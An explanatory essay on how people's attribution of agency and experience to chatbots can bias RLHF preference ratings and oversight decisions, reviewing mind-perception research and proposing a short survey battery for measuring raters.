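# How attributing minds to chatbots biases human feedback and oversight judgments

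## Perceived minds and the human judgments that AI training relies on

Mind attribution is treating or describing something as having mental capacities. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a paper on simulated conversations with chatbots, gives knowing, wanting, feeling and judging as examples. People attribute minds to each other, to their dogs, sometimes to their cars, and now to chatbots, which are programs built on large language models that reply in ordinary prose. The term applies whether or not the attribution is correct. Anthropomorphism is broader and means ascribing any human characteristic to something that isn't human. Calling a ship "she" is anthropomorphism even if nobody thinks the ship has a mind.

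Attributing minds to chatbots matters for AI development because developers rely partly on human judgment to train and check these systems. People rate answers, judge the quality of advice and explanations, and decide whether to correct or stop a system that misbehaves. If the sense that a chatbot has a mind shifts those judgments, it can affect how the next version behaves or lead people to leave a faulty one running.

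### Agency and experience

The standard way of dividing up perceived minds comes from a paper that predates modern chatbots, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Gray, Gray and Wegner ran a web survey about 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, a sociable robot named Kismet, and the respondent. Each respondent picked one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and rated all 78 pairs of characters on a five-point scale to show which of the two had more of it. The surveys covered 18 capacities, plus six personal judgments such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

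For each capacity, the researchers averaged the comparisons into one score per character, which gave them 18 columns of 13 numbers. Then they looked for columns that rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on pain also score high on fear, one scale may be enough to describe both. They used principal components analysis, which searches for a small number of scales that reproduce most of the variation in all the columns, and found that two scales accounted for 97% of it.

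The larger dimension, named experience, is the perceived capacity to feel. It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, agency, is the perceived capacity to think, plan and act, and included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The same being can be rated very differently on the two dimensions. For example, respondents gave God a great deal of agency and very little experience.

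The moral judgments are the best reason to keep agency and experience separate. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and only 0.22 with its experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. Wanting to save a character from destruction correlated with both. So asking only how much mind a person sees in a chatbot is a poor way to predict what that person will do next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI, that people who credit a system with competence or agency don't automatically credit it with feelings or welfare.

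These results call for some caution because the correlations run across 13 characters, only one of them a machine. Gray and colleagues also described that machine, the robot Kismet, as perceiving social signals and delivering "his own signals" in return, which already partly attributes a mind to it. Consciousness also doesn't fit neatly under either experience or agency. Its loading (roughly, its correlation with each scale) was 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so it was only narrowly grouped under experience. Asking raters whether a chatbot is "conscious" therefore probably measures some of both.

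Researchers since then have disagreed about how many dimensions there are. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that each respondent in the original survey had judged only a single capacity, which shows how people sort beings but shows little about which capacities they think belong together. They instead had each participant judge one character, in the first study either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities formed three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind, and each cluster mixed items from experience with items from agency. When they went back to comparing characters, the original two dimensions reappeared. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but different ones. Affect remained a single dimension, while agency split into two, one covering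 moral and mental self-regulation and the other covering perceiving, remembering and communicating.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, instead found a single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one, that accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation in ratings. Their participants each rated about 40 entities, from rocks to adult humans, on a short list of capacities. The researchers acknowledge that a longer list might have changed the result. The 2007 data were also close to one-dimensional, since the experience factor accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for only 8%. Results also vary by culture, as Willard and McNamara (2019) showed in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, which recovered agency and experience in two North American samples but needed a third factor, for social relationships, in Fiji.

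Agency and experience are useful for comparing one kind of being with another, which is roughly what a person does when deciding how to treat a chatbot. Researchers on robots and AI have mostly adopted the pair, although none of this shows that they are the basic dimensions of how people perceive minds. The labels vary. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* (Takahashi, Ban and Asada, 2016), for example, uses "emotion" and "intelligence" for two closely related dimensions. The questionnaires also differ in their questions and in how many scores they produce.

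### Belief, reflex and tone

A user who types "thanks, that was kind of you" to a chatbot may believe the chatbot is kind, but the same words fit several other states of mind. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, counts ten attitudes that could lie behind the sentence "the chatbot is conscious". They range from strategic pretence, as when a company markets a companion chatbot as caring but notes on a help page that it isn't sentient, to delusion. Between these are giving the answer that seems expected, playing along as one does with a cartoon character, half-believing, and believing outright. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, offers a simpler test: an attribution is "unironic" if the speaker means it literally and would stand by it when asked. Much friendly talk to chatbots would presumably fail this test of considered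 belief.

People can also respond socially without believing anything of the kind. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, often shortened to CASA: when a machine gives off social cues, people apply the rules they use with other people, automatically and without noticing. Researchers in this tradition keep the word "anthropomorphism" for the conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics, and Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, draw the same line between an intentional attribution and an unconscious response. (In the wider sense given at the start, anthropomorphism doesn't have to be deliberate.)

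In the best-known CASA experiment, students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own tutoring. Some rated the tutoring on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, an average of 5.6 against 4.5, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is asking. But each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and got an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with unfamiliar technology and fades as people get used to it, though she also allows that participants today may assume all computers are connected and so have been polite in both rooms. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that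 the effect should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues. This is a reasonable expectation, but the desktop studies can't show whether it is correct.

Whether raters treat a chatbot as having a mind out of belief or out of reflex matters in practice to anyone who runs a rating task. Reminding raters that the chatbot is software addresses a belief, but it may not change a habit they would deny having.

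Human-like tone is different again, because it is a property of the text. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures it with GPT-2, an older language model, by computing how much more probable a passage is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". By this measure, "Hello!" is human-like and a string of computer code is not. The calculation doesn't involve any readers. A reader can find a passage very human in tone without attributing a mind to its source, as people do with the recorded voice in a lift, and can also come away from terse, impersonal analysis convinced that something formidable is thinking. Tone may well be one cause of mind attribution, but it can't be used to measure it.

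### One question about an antibiotic

Cheng and colleagues reprint an everyday example in which someone asks for the dosage of Levaquin, an antibiotic. One version of the reply reports what the system found and says that the usual dose depends on the type of infection. The other opens with "Oh, hey!", rambles a little about how the dosage can depend, and closes by inviting more questions. If this exchange took place with a chatbot that a clinic offered its patients, human judgment would be involved at three points.

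The earliest judgment comes before the clinic has bought the system. A rater working for the developer reads the question with both replies side by side and marks which is better, which is called a preference rating. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The rater may have held the conversation (first-party rating) or only be reading it (third-party rating).

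A single rating has little effect, so developers collect many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rules of thumb: 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, four to eight responses to each, three annotators per pair at $2 to $5 a comparison, and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. The developer then uses a standard formula for paired comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like that response. In the last step, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, the developer uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the chatbot so that it more often produces responses the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on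 the preferences, but the ratings are just as important.

The reward model receives raters' choices without the reasons for them. If raters pick the chatty Levaquin reply because it feels as though a nice person wrote it, the model is trained only on the fact that the chatty reply won, and it can then extend that pattern to responses no human rated. Ratings are also noisy. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random inconsistency of that kind largely averages out over a big dataset, but a bias that many raters share remains however many ratings the developer collects.

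The patient then reads the reply and decides whether to act on it. Acting on it is reliance, which is different from telling a survey that one trusts the chatbot. The patient might also ask why the dose varies and be told that it depends partly on how well the kidneys work. That explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the answer. It can be true of the drug and still have played no part in generating the dose. An auditor who grades such explanations has to consider whether they are faithful, but a patient who pictures a pharmacist thinking aloud may never do so.

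The last point comes when something goes wrong, such as when a nurse discovers that the chatbot has been quoting the dose for the wrong infection. When she reports this in the chat, it replies with a warm apology and a promise to be more careful. The clinic's manager then has to make an oversight judgment about whether to approve the system as it is, have it corrected, restrict it to questions about opening hours, switch it off temporarily, or retire it. If the manager sees agency in the chatbot, she might conclude that it has understood its mistake and will improve. If she sees experience in it, she might feel that switching it off is unkind. She might also do neither and look up the error rate. The apologetic manner that influences her may itself be partly the result of raters who liked apologies.

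### What counts as a distortion

Mind attribution distorts a judgment when it changes the judgment but the property being judged stays the same. Researchers can test for distortion by varying the attribution while holding that property constant and checking whether the judgment changes.

Take one of the Levaquin replies and fix every word of it. Raters are to score its accuracy. Half of them, chosen at random, first read a description of the chatbot as something that understands and cares; the other half read a description of it as software that predicts text. Write J(q, a) for the average score, where q is the quality of the reply and a is how much mind the raters attribute to its source. The distortion is then

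J(q, a_high) − J(q, a_low)

with the same q in both terms. It can be positive, negative or zero. People might go easy on a reply that seems to come from someone who cares, or they might hold it to a stricter standard.

The main difficulty is changing only a while keeping q fixed. Comparing the chatty Levaquin reply with the plain one doesn't achieve this, because the texts differ. If raters are asked which reply is more pleasant to read, the chatty one may actually be more pleasant, so a rater who chooses it may be right. Telling raters that a pharmacist wrote the reply doesn't isolate a either, because this source label (what a rater is told about who or what wrote a response) changes how much expertise they expect as well as how much mind they attribute to the writer.

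The test doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds, which experts haven't settled. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in current chatbots, while Shevlin describes deep division over the broader question of mental states. Both groups of raters judge output from the same system, so whether that system has a mind can't explain a difference between their judgments. Similarly, if a teacher gives the same essay different marks under different names, we can detect the problem without measuring the pupils' intelligence.

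Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show which is more accurate. Raters who think the source is mindless software may mark a correct answer too low, and attributing a mind to the source would then bring their scores closer to what the answer deserves. Checking which score is more accurate requires an outside standard, such as the dose printed on the drug's label.

Bias is harder to identify in oversight judgments. The manager's estimate of how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong is biased if it changes with how much of a mind she sees in the chatbot while the error record stays the same. It is less clear whether her reluctance to switch the chatbot off is a bias. Some philosophers would object to calling it one, and whether she has a moral reason to hesitate may depend on whether the chatbot can be harmed.

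## Measuring how much mind a rater sees in a chatbot

To test for distortion, an auditor needs to know how much mind raters attribute to a chatbot, or at least which of two groups attributes more. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard instrument. *The human-robot interaction scale database*, a catalogue of questionnaires, lists four competing scales for mind perception alone. The easiest option is to ask raters whether the chatbot is conscious instead of using a scale.

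### One question about consciousness

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 US residents read a short description of ChatGPT and rate it from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). After they published the results in 2024, the figure that spread was 67%, the share who attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. That share includes everyone who chose a number above 1, even a 2, and the average rating was about 26. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim in Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* that most people believe chatbots have conscious experiences "just like humans". *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same scale with 1,736 people in Poland and found that 74% chose a number above 1.

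The format of the question greatly affects the answers. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative US survey in which only 10% said that ChatGPT is sentient, which the survey defined as having positive and negative experiences. Sentience is narrower than consciousness, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Someone who thinks a chatbot is almost certainly not conscious can answer 5 on a 100-point scale and still not say yes when asked whether it is.

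It's also unclear what the number measures. Live Science describes it as confidence, with 100 meaning absolute confidence that ChatGPT is conscious. The Polish study treats it as an amount and counts people who attributed "at least minimal consciousness". A rater who picks 20 could mean that there is a one-in-five chance the chatbot has a full inner life, or that it certainly has a faint one.

Respondents may also understand the word "conscious" differently from researchers. Philosophers of consciousness usually mean phenomenal consciousness, which is there being something it is like to be the thing in question. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reviews the argument that ordinary people have no such concept. If so, some respondents are answering a different question, perhaps whether ChatGPT is alert or clever. Loose survey wording adds to the confusion. The Collective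 Intelligence Project reports that 36.3% of people worldwide have felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". That combines two questions, and both are about a passing impression, which a person can have without believing it.

A single item takes a few seconds and allows comparison with earlier surveys. It can't separate agency from experience.

### Batteries of capacities

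A battery is a list of capacities that the rater scores one by one. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT on 20 capacities, each from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12.

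Everyone in this study judged ChatGPT, and their answers varied mainly in how much intelligence and how much experience they attributed to it. This matters for studying raters because the original two dimensions came from comparing different beings, and might not have described how people differ when they all judge the same thing. It therefore makes sense to give each rater two scores.

Longer question batteries cover more capacities but require more attention from raters. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 people about 40 capacities, each on its own page. They excluded anyone who finished in under 80 seconds or typically spent less than a second on an item. They sorted the items into the body, heart and mind clusters that Weisman and colleagues had found before modern chatbots existed. On a scale from 1 to 7, mind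 items averaged 4.68, heart items 2.63 and body items 1.66.

Those clusters fit chatbots badly. The heart cluster contains "doing computations" along with "feeling depressed", and the body cluster contains "having thoughts" along with "getting hungry". Nearly everyone would agree that a language model can do computations but deny that it can feel depressed, so the heart average combines very different judgments. Researchers who borrow a long battery should check that the items they average correlate among their own raters.

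Short questionnaires can be reasonably reliable. *Robots with Display Screens* used six items, three for agency (thinking, recognising emotions, communicating) and three for experience (pleasure, pain, being conscious). Reliability, which approaches 1 when people answer the items in a set consistently, ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. Ladak and colleagues used only two items per dimension and reported 0.83 for agency and 0.97 for experience. But their participants judged everything from plates to people, and answers to two questions about feeling will agree closely when the things being judged differ that much. Reliability would probably be lower if all the raters judged one chatbot.

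Averaging agency and experience items into one score loses most of the benefit of measuring both. In *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, Lee and Hahn (2024) averaged two agency items and two experience items about a chatbot named Allen, and their 137 Korean participants had a mean score of 2.9 out of 7. Participants could have produced that mean by seeing a moderate amount of both qualities, or by seeing a capable machine with no feelings.

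### Comparing the chatbot with a rock and an ant

An experience score of 12 out of 100 is hard to interpret alone, so Ladak and colleagues had people rate other things as well as AI systems. Each of their 975 US participants saw 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated how far each entity could feel pain and pleasure, make plans and work towards goals, and exercise self-control.

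Average experience scores for the AI systems ranged from 4.9 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, compared with 96.9 for adult humans. ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from a rock's. Agency scores were higher, from 21.9 for Jennie to 39.4 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, but participants still gave every AI system less agency than an ant.

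*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) also compared ChatGPT with other beings and got a very different ranking. Its 529 participants placed ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots on a factor Stone calls Thinking. On Experience, they placed it above only robots. Both studies found, roughly, that people see little feeling in ChatGPT, but they differ on whether it ranks above or below animals on the other dimension.

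The choice of items is the most likely explanation. An ant plainly works towards goals, and Ladak and colleagues' description of it mentioned nest-building and finding food. Their description of ChatGPT mentioned conversation and answering questions. If they had asked about knowing things or using language, the ant would surely have scored lower than ChatGPT. This fits Malle's division of agency, which separates self-regulation from remembering and communicating. A questionnaire about chatbots should cover both parts, because a rater may think a chatbot knows a lot but doubt that it wants anything.

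Comparing a chatbot with other entities takes time, since each one adds another set of questions. It may also change the ratings, because a chatbot can seem to have less of a mind beside a toddler than beside a plate. Comparisons are most useful in an occasional calibration survey. Even then, a mind score won't predict every moral judgment. The participants who rated ChatGPT's capacity to feel as similar to a rock's rated its moral agency (whether it can do wrong and deserves to be held responsible) about the same as a cat's. Auditors of oversight decisions should therefore ask about responsibility separately.

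Much of this evidence concerns ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and 2024, but more recent figures show the same gap between agency and experience. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience, with individual agency scores ranging from about 1 to 6. After interacting with a particular AI companion, they rated it at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. The averages changed little, but agency scores varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 1.06 to 1.53. Some of that increase may come from the experiment's design, since some participants were told that the companion had a deep mind and others that it had none.

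### Why the average misleads

Most people give a chatbot very low scores for consciousness and feeling, and a minority give high ones. When Colombatto and colleagues repeated the single consciousness question in 2024, 43% of participants chose the lowest possible answer. The median was 6 and the mean was 21.5, so the mean represents neither the typical participant nor those who saw much consciousness. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found a similar split in ratings of imagined future systems that behave just like humans. Across experiments with 3,455 people, the average rating was about the same as for an ant, but many individual ratings were very high.

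Two pools of raters can give a chatbot the same mean score for its capacity to feel, yet differ in ways that matter for training data. For example, if all 100 raters in one pool answer 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, their mean is 10. The mean is also 10 in a pool where 80 raters answer 0 and 20 answer 50.

Now suppose that this attribution affects preference ratings only when it is fairly strong. Raters who score the chatbot above 40 choose the warmer of two equally good replies 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. The first pool shows no distortion. The second pool chooses the warmer reply in

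0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

of comparisons. If three raters drawn at random judge each pair, high scorers will form the majority on about one pair in ten, and on those pairs a majority vote won't protect the result.

The mean alone may not be enough, because an auditor has no reason to assume in advance that the effect grows in a straight line. If each point on the scale added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of choosing the warmer reply, both pools would choose it 54% of the time, and the mean would be enough. It's safer to also report the median, the share of raters at the bottom of the scale, and the share above a cut-off fixed before anyone looks at the data.

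The distribution also helps a developer decide what to do. The developer can check whether the 20 high scorers in the second pool rate differently from their colleagues, but can't do this in the first pool because it has no distinct group to compare.

### What people mean by a high score

Several of the ten attitudes that Peters lists could lead a rater to give a chatbot a high score for mind without believing that it has one. He distinguishes practical commitment, a readiness to say that a chatbot is conscious, from epistemic commitment, which is treating the claim as true in one's own reasoning and decisions. Surveys measure the first directly, but researchers have to infer the second.

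Some respondents may say yes because news stories and chatbots themselves use so much psychological language that it seems to be the expected answer. Others may be showing loyalty to a community, such as a forum for fans of a companion chatbot. Peters compares this to research on partisans who endorse wild claims about politicians without acting as if they believed them. Still others may accept that a chatbot is conscious as a precaution against mistreating it, without a firm view on whether it is. They might hesitate to switch a chatbot off yet have no tendency to overrate its answers.

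Raters can also feel pressure to deny that a chatbot has a mind. Those who work for an AI developer might suspect that "no" is the professional answer and give it regardless of what they feel. Peters notes that someone can sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

Asking raters what they meant is a partial remedy. A rater who scored the chatbot above zero on feeling pain can say whether the score was literal, a guess or a figure of speech. Researchers can also ask about consequences, such as whether deleting the chatbot would be bad for it. A rater who says it suffers but sees nothing bad in deleting it may have been speaking loosely, or may think deletion is painless.

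Researchers can also measure indirectly how much mind a rater sees in a chatbot, for example by analysing how the rater describes it. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini that was prompted to act either more or less like a person. Afterwards they answered four survey questions about how human-like it seemed and wrote a short paragraph describing it. The researchers then used a language model to calculate whether human pronouns or "it" fitted better where the paragraph referred to the chatbot.

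The groups' survey averages differed clearly, at 4 and 3.25 out of 5. The difference was less clear in the paragraphs, where, at the median, human pronouns were about four times as likely as non-human ones in one group and three times as likely in the other. Even people who met the less human-like version described it in sentences that would suit a person. This isn't surprising, since "it gave me good ideas for my trip" would work just as well about a friend. The survey covers human-likeness and the pronoun calculation covers phrasing, so neither really measures how much mind people see in the chatbot.

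Counting words about thinking and feeling comes closer to measuring how much mind a rater sees in a chatbot, but *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* points out that a count doesn't record whose mind the words describe. For example, "I feel you don't understand" describes both the user's feelings and the chatbot's lack of understanding. The paper labels each message by who is attributing a mind and to whom, which gives more information but takes much more work.

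Other researchers have used small tasks. Lee and Hahn showed participants a cartoon in which the chatbot receives a gift it didn't want and tells a white lie, and treated the participants' responses as a sign of implicit mind perception. In *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, Arico, Fiala and colleagues had people judge under time pressure whether various entities had certain mental properties. Takahashi and colleagues recovered their two dimensions from people's general impressions of a target without asking about mental capacities, so their method is less likely to suggest the idea of a mind to raters.

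Implicit measures can't simply replace a questionnaire. In Lee and Hahn's study, people who reported seeing more mind in the chatbot found its messages more helpful overall, whereas the implicit measure mattered mainly when the chatbot offered sympathy. The two apparently measure different things. A rating programme that can use only one should probably choose the questionnaire, since its questions at least concern the right subject.

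### When to ask

People's answers to a survey question can depend on the other questions shown with it. In *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, UK participants read about humans and machines that responded more or less sensitively to their surroundings. When participants rated only awareness, they gave higher scores to both humans and machines that behaved more sensitively. When they also rated consciousness, the machine's awareness scores rose only up to a limit, and they judged a highly sensitive machine less aware than an equally sensitive human. Asking about consciousness seems to have reminded people of a distinction they make between humans and machines. A question about consciousness should therefore come after the questions about other capacities, on its own page.

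Ratings may also depend on when people give them. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned people to rate ChatGPT's mental states either before or after a task in which they received advice under its name. Consciousness ratings averaged 24.2 when people did the task first and 18.7 when they gave the ratings first. This is weak evidence of an order effect, because the difference only just passed the usual significance threshold and a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no difference.

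For a rating programme, the worse risk is that answering the scale changes the ratings. A rater who has just considered whether a chatbot feels pain may read its next apology with more sympathy or more suspicion. Raters should therefore complete the scale after they have given their preferences, since the developer's main aim is to collect preference data.

When raters are asked afterwards, those who liked the replies may credit the chatbot with more mind because they liked them, and the resulting correlation would look just like mind attribution raising the ratings. Adding a measurement well beforehand helps with this. In the 2026 companion study, participants answered questions about AI in general before the interaction and about the specific system after it. A programme could put the early questions in a recruitment survey, days before any rating and among questions on other subjects.

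Recruitment is also the time to measure a rater's general tendency to see minds in nonhuman things. The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire measures this tendency with 30 items about technology, nature and animals. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* classifies it as a measure of a lasting trait rather than of a person's impression of a particular machine. The questionnaire could help explain why one rater gives every chatbot high scores, but it can't replace questions about the chatbot under review.

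Randomly assigning raters to groups can show whether the scale itself affects their ratings. One small group answers it before rating, another answers it afterwards and a third never sees it. If the first group's preferences differ from those of the other two, the questions have affected the ratings. Raters who work for months know after one survey what the researchers are interested in, so surveying a fresh sample each time keeps most of the pool unaware.

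### A short battery

The following items take a few minutes at the end of a rating session. The capacity items are lightly reworded from Ladak and colleagues and from Colombatto and colleagues.

1. "Describe the chatbot whose replies you rated, in two or three sentences."
2. "To what extent is this chatbot capable of each of the following?" Raters answer from 0 (not at all) to 100 (a great deal), with the items in random order:
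   - knowing things
   - reasoning
   - making plans and working towards goals
   - exercising self-control
   - feeling physical or emotional pain
   - feeling physical or emotional pleasure
3. On a new page, the consciousness question with its original scale from 1 to 100.
4. For anyone who gave more than the lowest score on pain, pleasure or consciousness: "Which is closest to what you meant?" The options are "it literally has this", "it might have this", "it was a way of speaking" and "I don't know".

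Raters write the description first, before the other items can prompt them to use mental vocabulary. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should then code it for claims about what the chatbot thinks, wants or feels. With thousands of raters, coding a random sample is enough.

The six capacities give three scores of two items each: knowledge and reasoning, planning and self-control, and experience. The first two are both forms of agency, and an auditor should merge them only if they are correlated in the programme's own data. The consciousness question allows comparison with published surveys. A programme that doesn't need the comparison could instead ask how likely it is that the chatbot has any conscious experiences, which removes the ambiguity over whether a rating reflects the rater's confidence that the chatbot is conscious or how much consciousness they attribute to it.

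Researchers have tested these items in other combinations but not as this set, so a pilot with a few dozen raters should come first. The pilot should repeat the items after a week or two to see whether raters give similar answers. Two-item scores are too coarse for judging individual raters and work better for comparing groups.

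## What makes people see more or less mind in a chatbot

A rater's score on such a battery can differ from a colleague's, or from the same rater's score three months earlier. A feedback programme has some control over several likely causes: the content of the replies, how many of them a rater reads, how warm the system is over weeks of work, and whom the programme hires. Some studies of these causes randomly assign people to different texts or chatbots, so a later difference in perceived mind is probably an effect of the assignment. Others only compare people who already differ, such as heavy and light users, and any difference in perceived mind between those groups could have other causes.

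### What a reply talks about

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, looked for the features of a text that make its source seem conscious. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features:

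- reflection on its own inner states
- expression of its own emotions
- empathy with other people
- logical reasoning
- knowledge
- fluency
- unexpectedness
- expression of a distinct point of view

Then 123 South Korean adults read all 99 passages, knowing that an AI had written them, and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers fitted a separate linear regression for each participant to estimate how that person's ratings changed with each feature when the other seven stayed the same. Together, the features predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 of those 82 and emotional expression for 35, and both generally went with higher ratings. Knowledge was also significant for 39, but mostly went with lower ratings. Empathy made little difference. Based on these results,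 a chatbot seems more conscious when it expresses its own emotions ("it makes me sad to hear that"), but not when it empathizes with the user ("that must be painful for you").

These figures are counts of people, and Kang and colleagues give no pooled estimate of how many points a self-reflective passage adds, so a programme can't use the study to predict the size of the effect. People also responded to the same feature in opposite ways. When the researchers grouped participants with similar patterns, they found seven groups, including one that rated fluent passages lower and another that rated them higher.

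The results are also correlational, because nobody rewrote a passage to add or remove a feature. A passage in which the model reflects on its inner states probably differs from one about tax law in many other ways. The features also overlapped, and the check for overlap would have passed a feature even if the other seven predicted almost 90% of its variation. The rule for reconciling the three researchers' scores applied when they differed by more than four points, which is impossible on a five-point scale, so it's unclear how well they agreed.

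*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people described a personal problem to a chatbot. For five seconds before the reply, they saw a "thinking" pane showing an aim to be emotionally supportive, a pane showing an aim to give expert guidance, or no pane, chosen at random. The same instructions generated the final advice in all three conditions. Participants described the chatbot with supportive thinking as warm and empathic, the one with expert thinking as competent and trustworthy, and the one without a pane as unengaging and making little effort. This is only indirect evidence about mind attribution, because warmth and competence aren't the same as experience and agency. But it suggests that raters who can see a model's reasoning text may form a different impression of the model even when the answer is equally good.

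Changing a chatbot's whole style has a more consistent effect. In the Gemini experiment described earlier, participants rated the model as more human-like when it was prompted to act more like a person. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* that more human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country they sampled, although its effects on trust and engagement varied by country.

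The queue of replies a rater is assigned can affect how much mind they see in a chatbot. A rater who checks antibiotic doses sees mostly factual text, the kind that lowered perceived consciousness for many of Kang's participants. A rater assigned to companion conversations, or to questions about AI itself, sees far more talk of feelings and self-reflection. Even in a mixed queue, if 2% of replies contain such talk, a rater who reads 300 replies a day sees about six of them. None of these studies tested whether six such replies stand out among 300. If a programme gives different queues to different raters, a gap in their mind scores could come from the raters or the queues. Assigning the queues at random would separate the two.

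### A first look at a chatbot's answers

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments in which people rated the agency and experience of chatbots such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses, and others talked to one themselves. Even a brief demonstration raised perceived agency, and in some cases perceived experience, according to the team's account for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). The account doesn't give the size of these effects.

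Reading selected examples sometimes raised mind attribution more than talking to the chatbot did. The researchers think this happened because many people used the chatbot like a search engine, asking plain factual questions, whereas the examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. This fits Kang's finding on knowledge. The result also means that a third-party rater, who only reads the conversation, isn't necessarily less affected than a first-party rater, who takes part in it.

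*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2023) found that the size of the increase varied with a person's general propensity to anthropomorphise. The 2026 experiments found that people with a stronger propensity, and people with more previous exposure to chatbots, attributed more mind overall. The brief exposure was part of the experiment, but the researchers didn't assign anyone a propensity or a history of chatbot use, so the findings about those two factors are correlational.

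The increase may not be specific to chatbots. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants rated their own agency and experience before and after reading a language model's responses. Their ratings of themselves rose, and they came to see both qualities as less uniquely human. Perhaps the reading made them more generous in attributing mind, or perhaps they used the scale differently the second time. A programme that measures its raters before and after a week of work therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice without reading any chatbot replies. It also shouldn't treat the raters' scores for humans as a fixed reference point.

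Other evidence on brief contact is mixed. Colombatto's participants gave slightly higher consciousness ratings if they had just received ChatGPT's advice, but the evidence for this difference was weak. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* found no rise in average ratings after the conversation, but the question had changed from AI in general to one companion, so the ratings aren't directly comparable. What people are told about a system can also matter. Pauketat and colleagues found that vignettes calling an AI sentient raised mind perception more than ones calling it autonomous, but Stone changed the framing of a news story and saw no effect.

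Professional raters have usually had this brief exposure before they rate anything. If their onboarding material shows only a model's most impressive replies, it closely resembles the curated examples that raised mind attribution in the experiments. A programme that wants a baseline score should collect it before onboarding, and should probably include some dull and mistaken replies in its onboarding examples.

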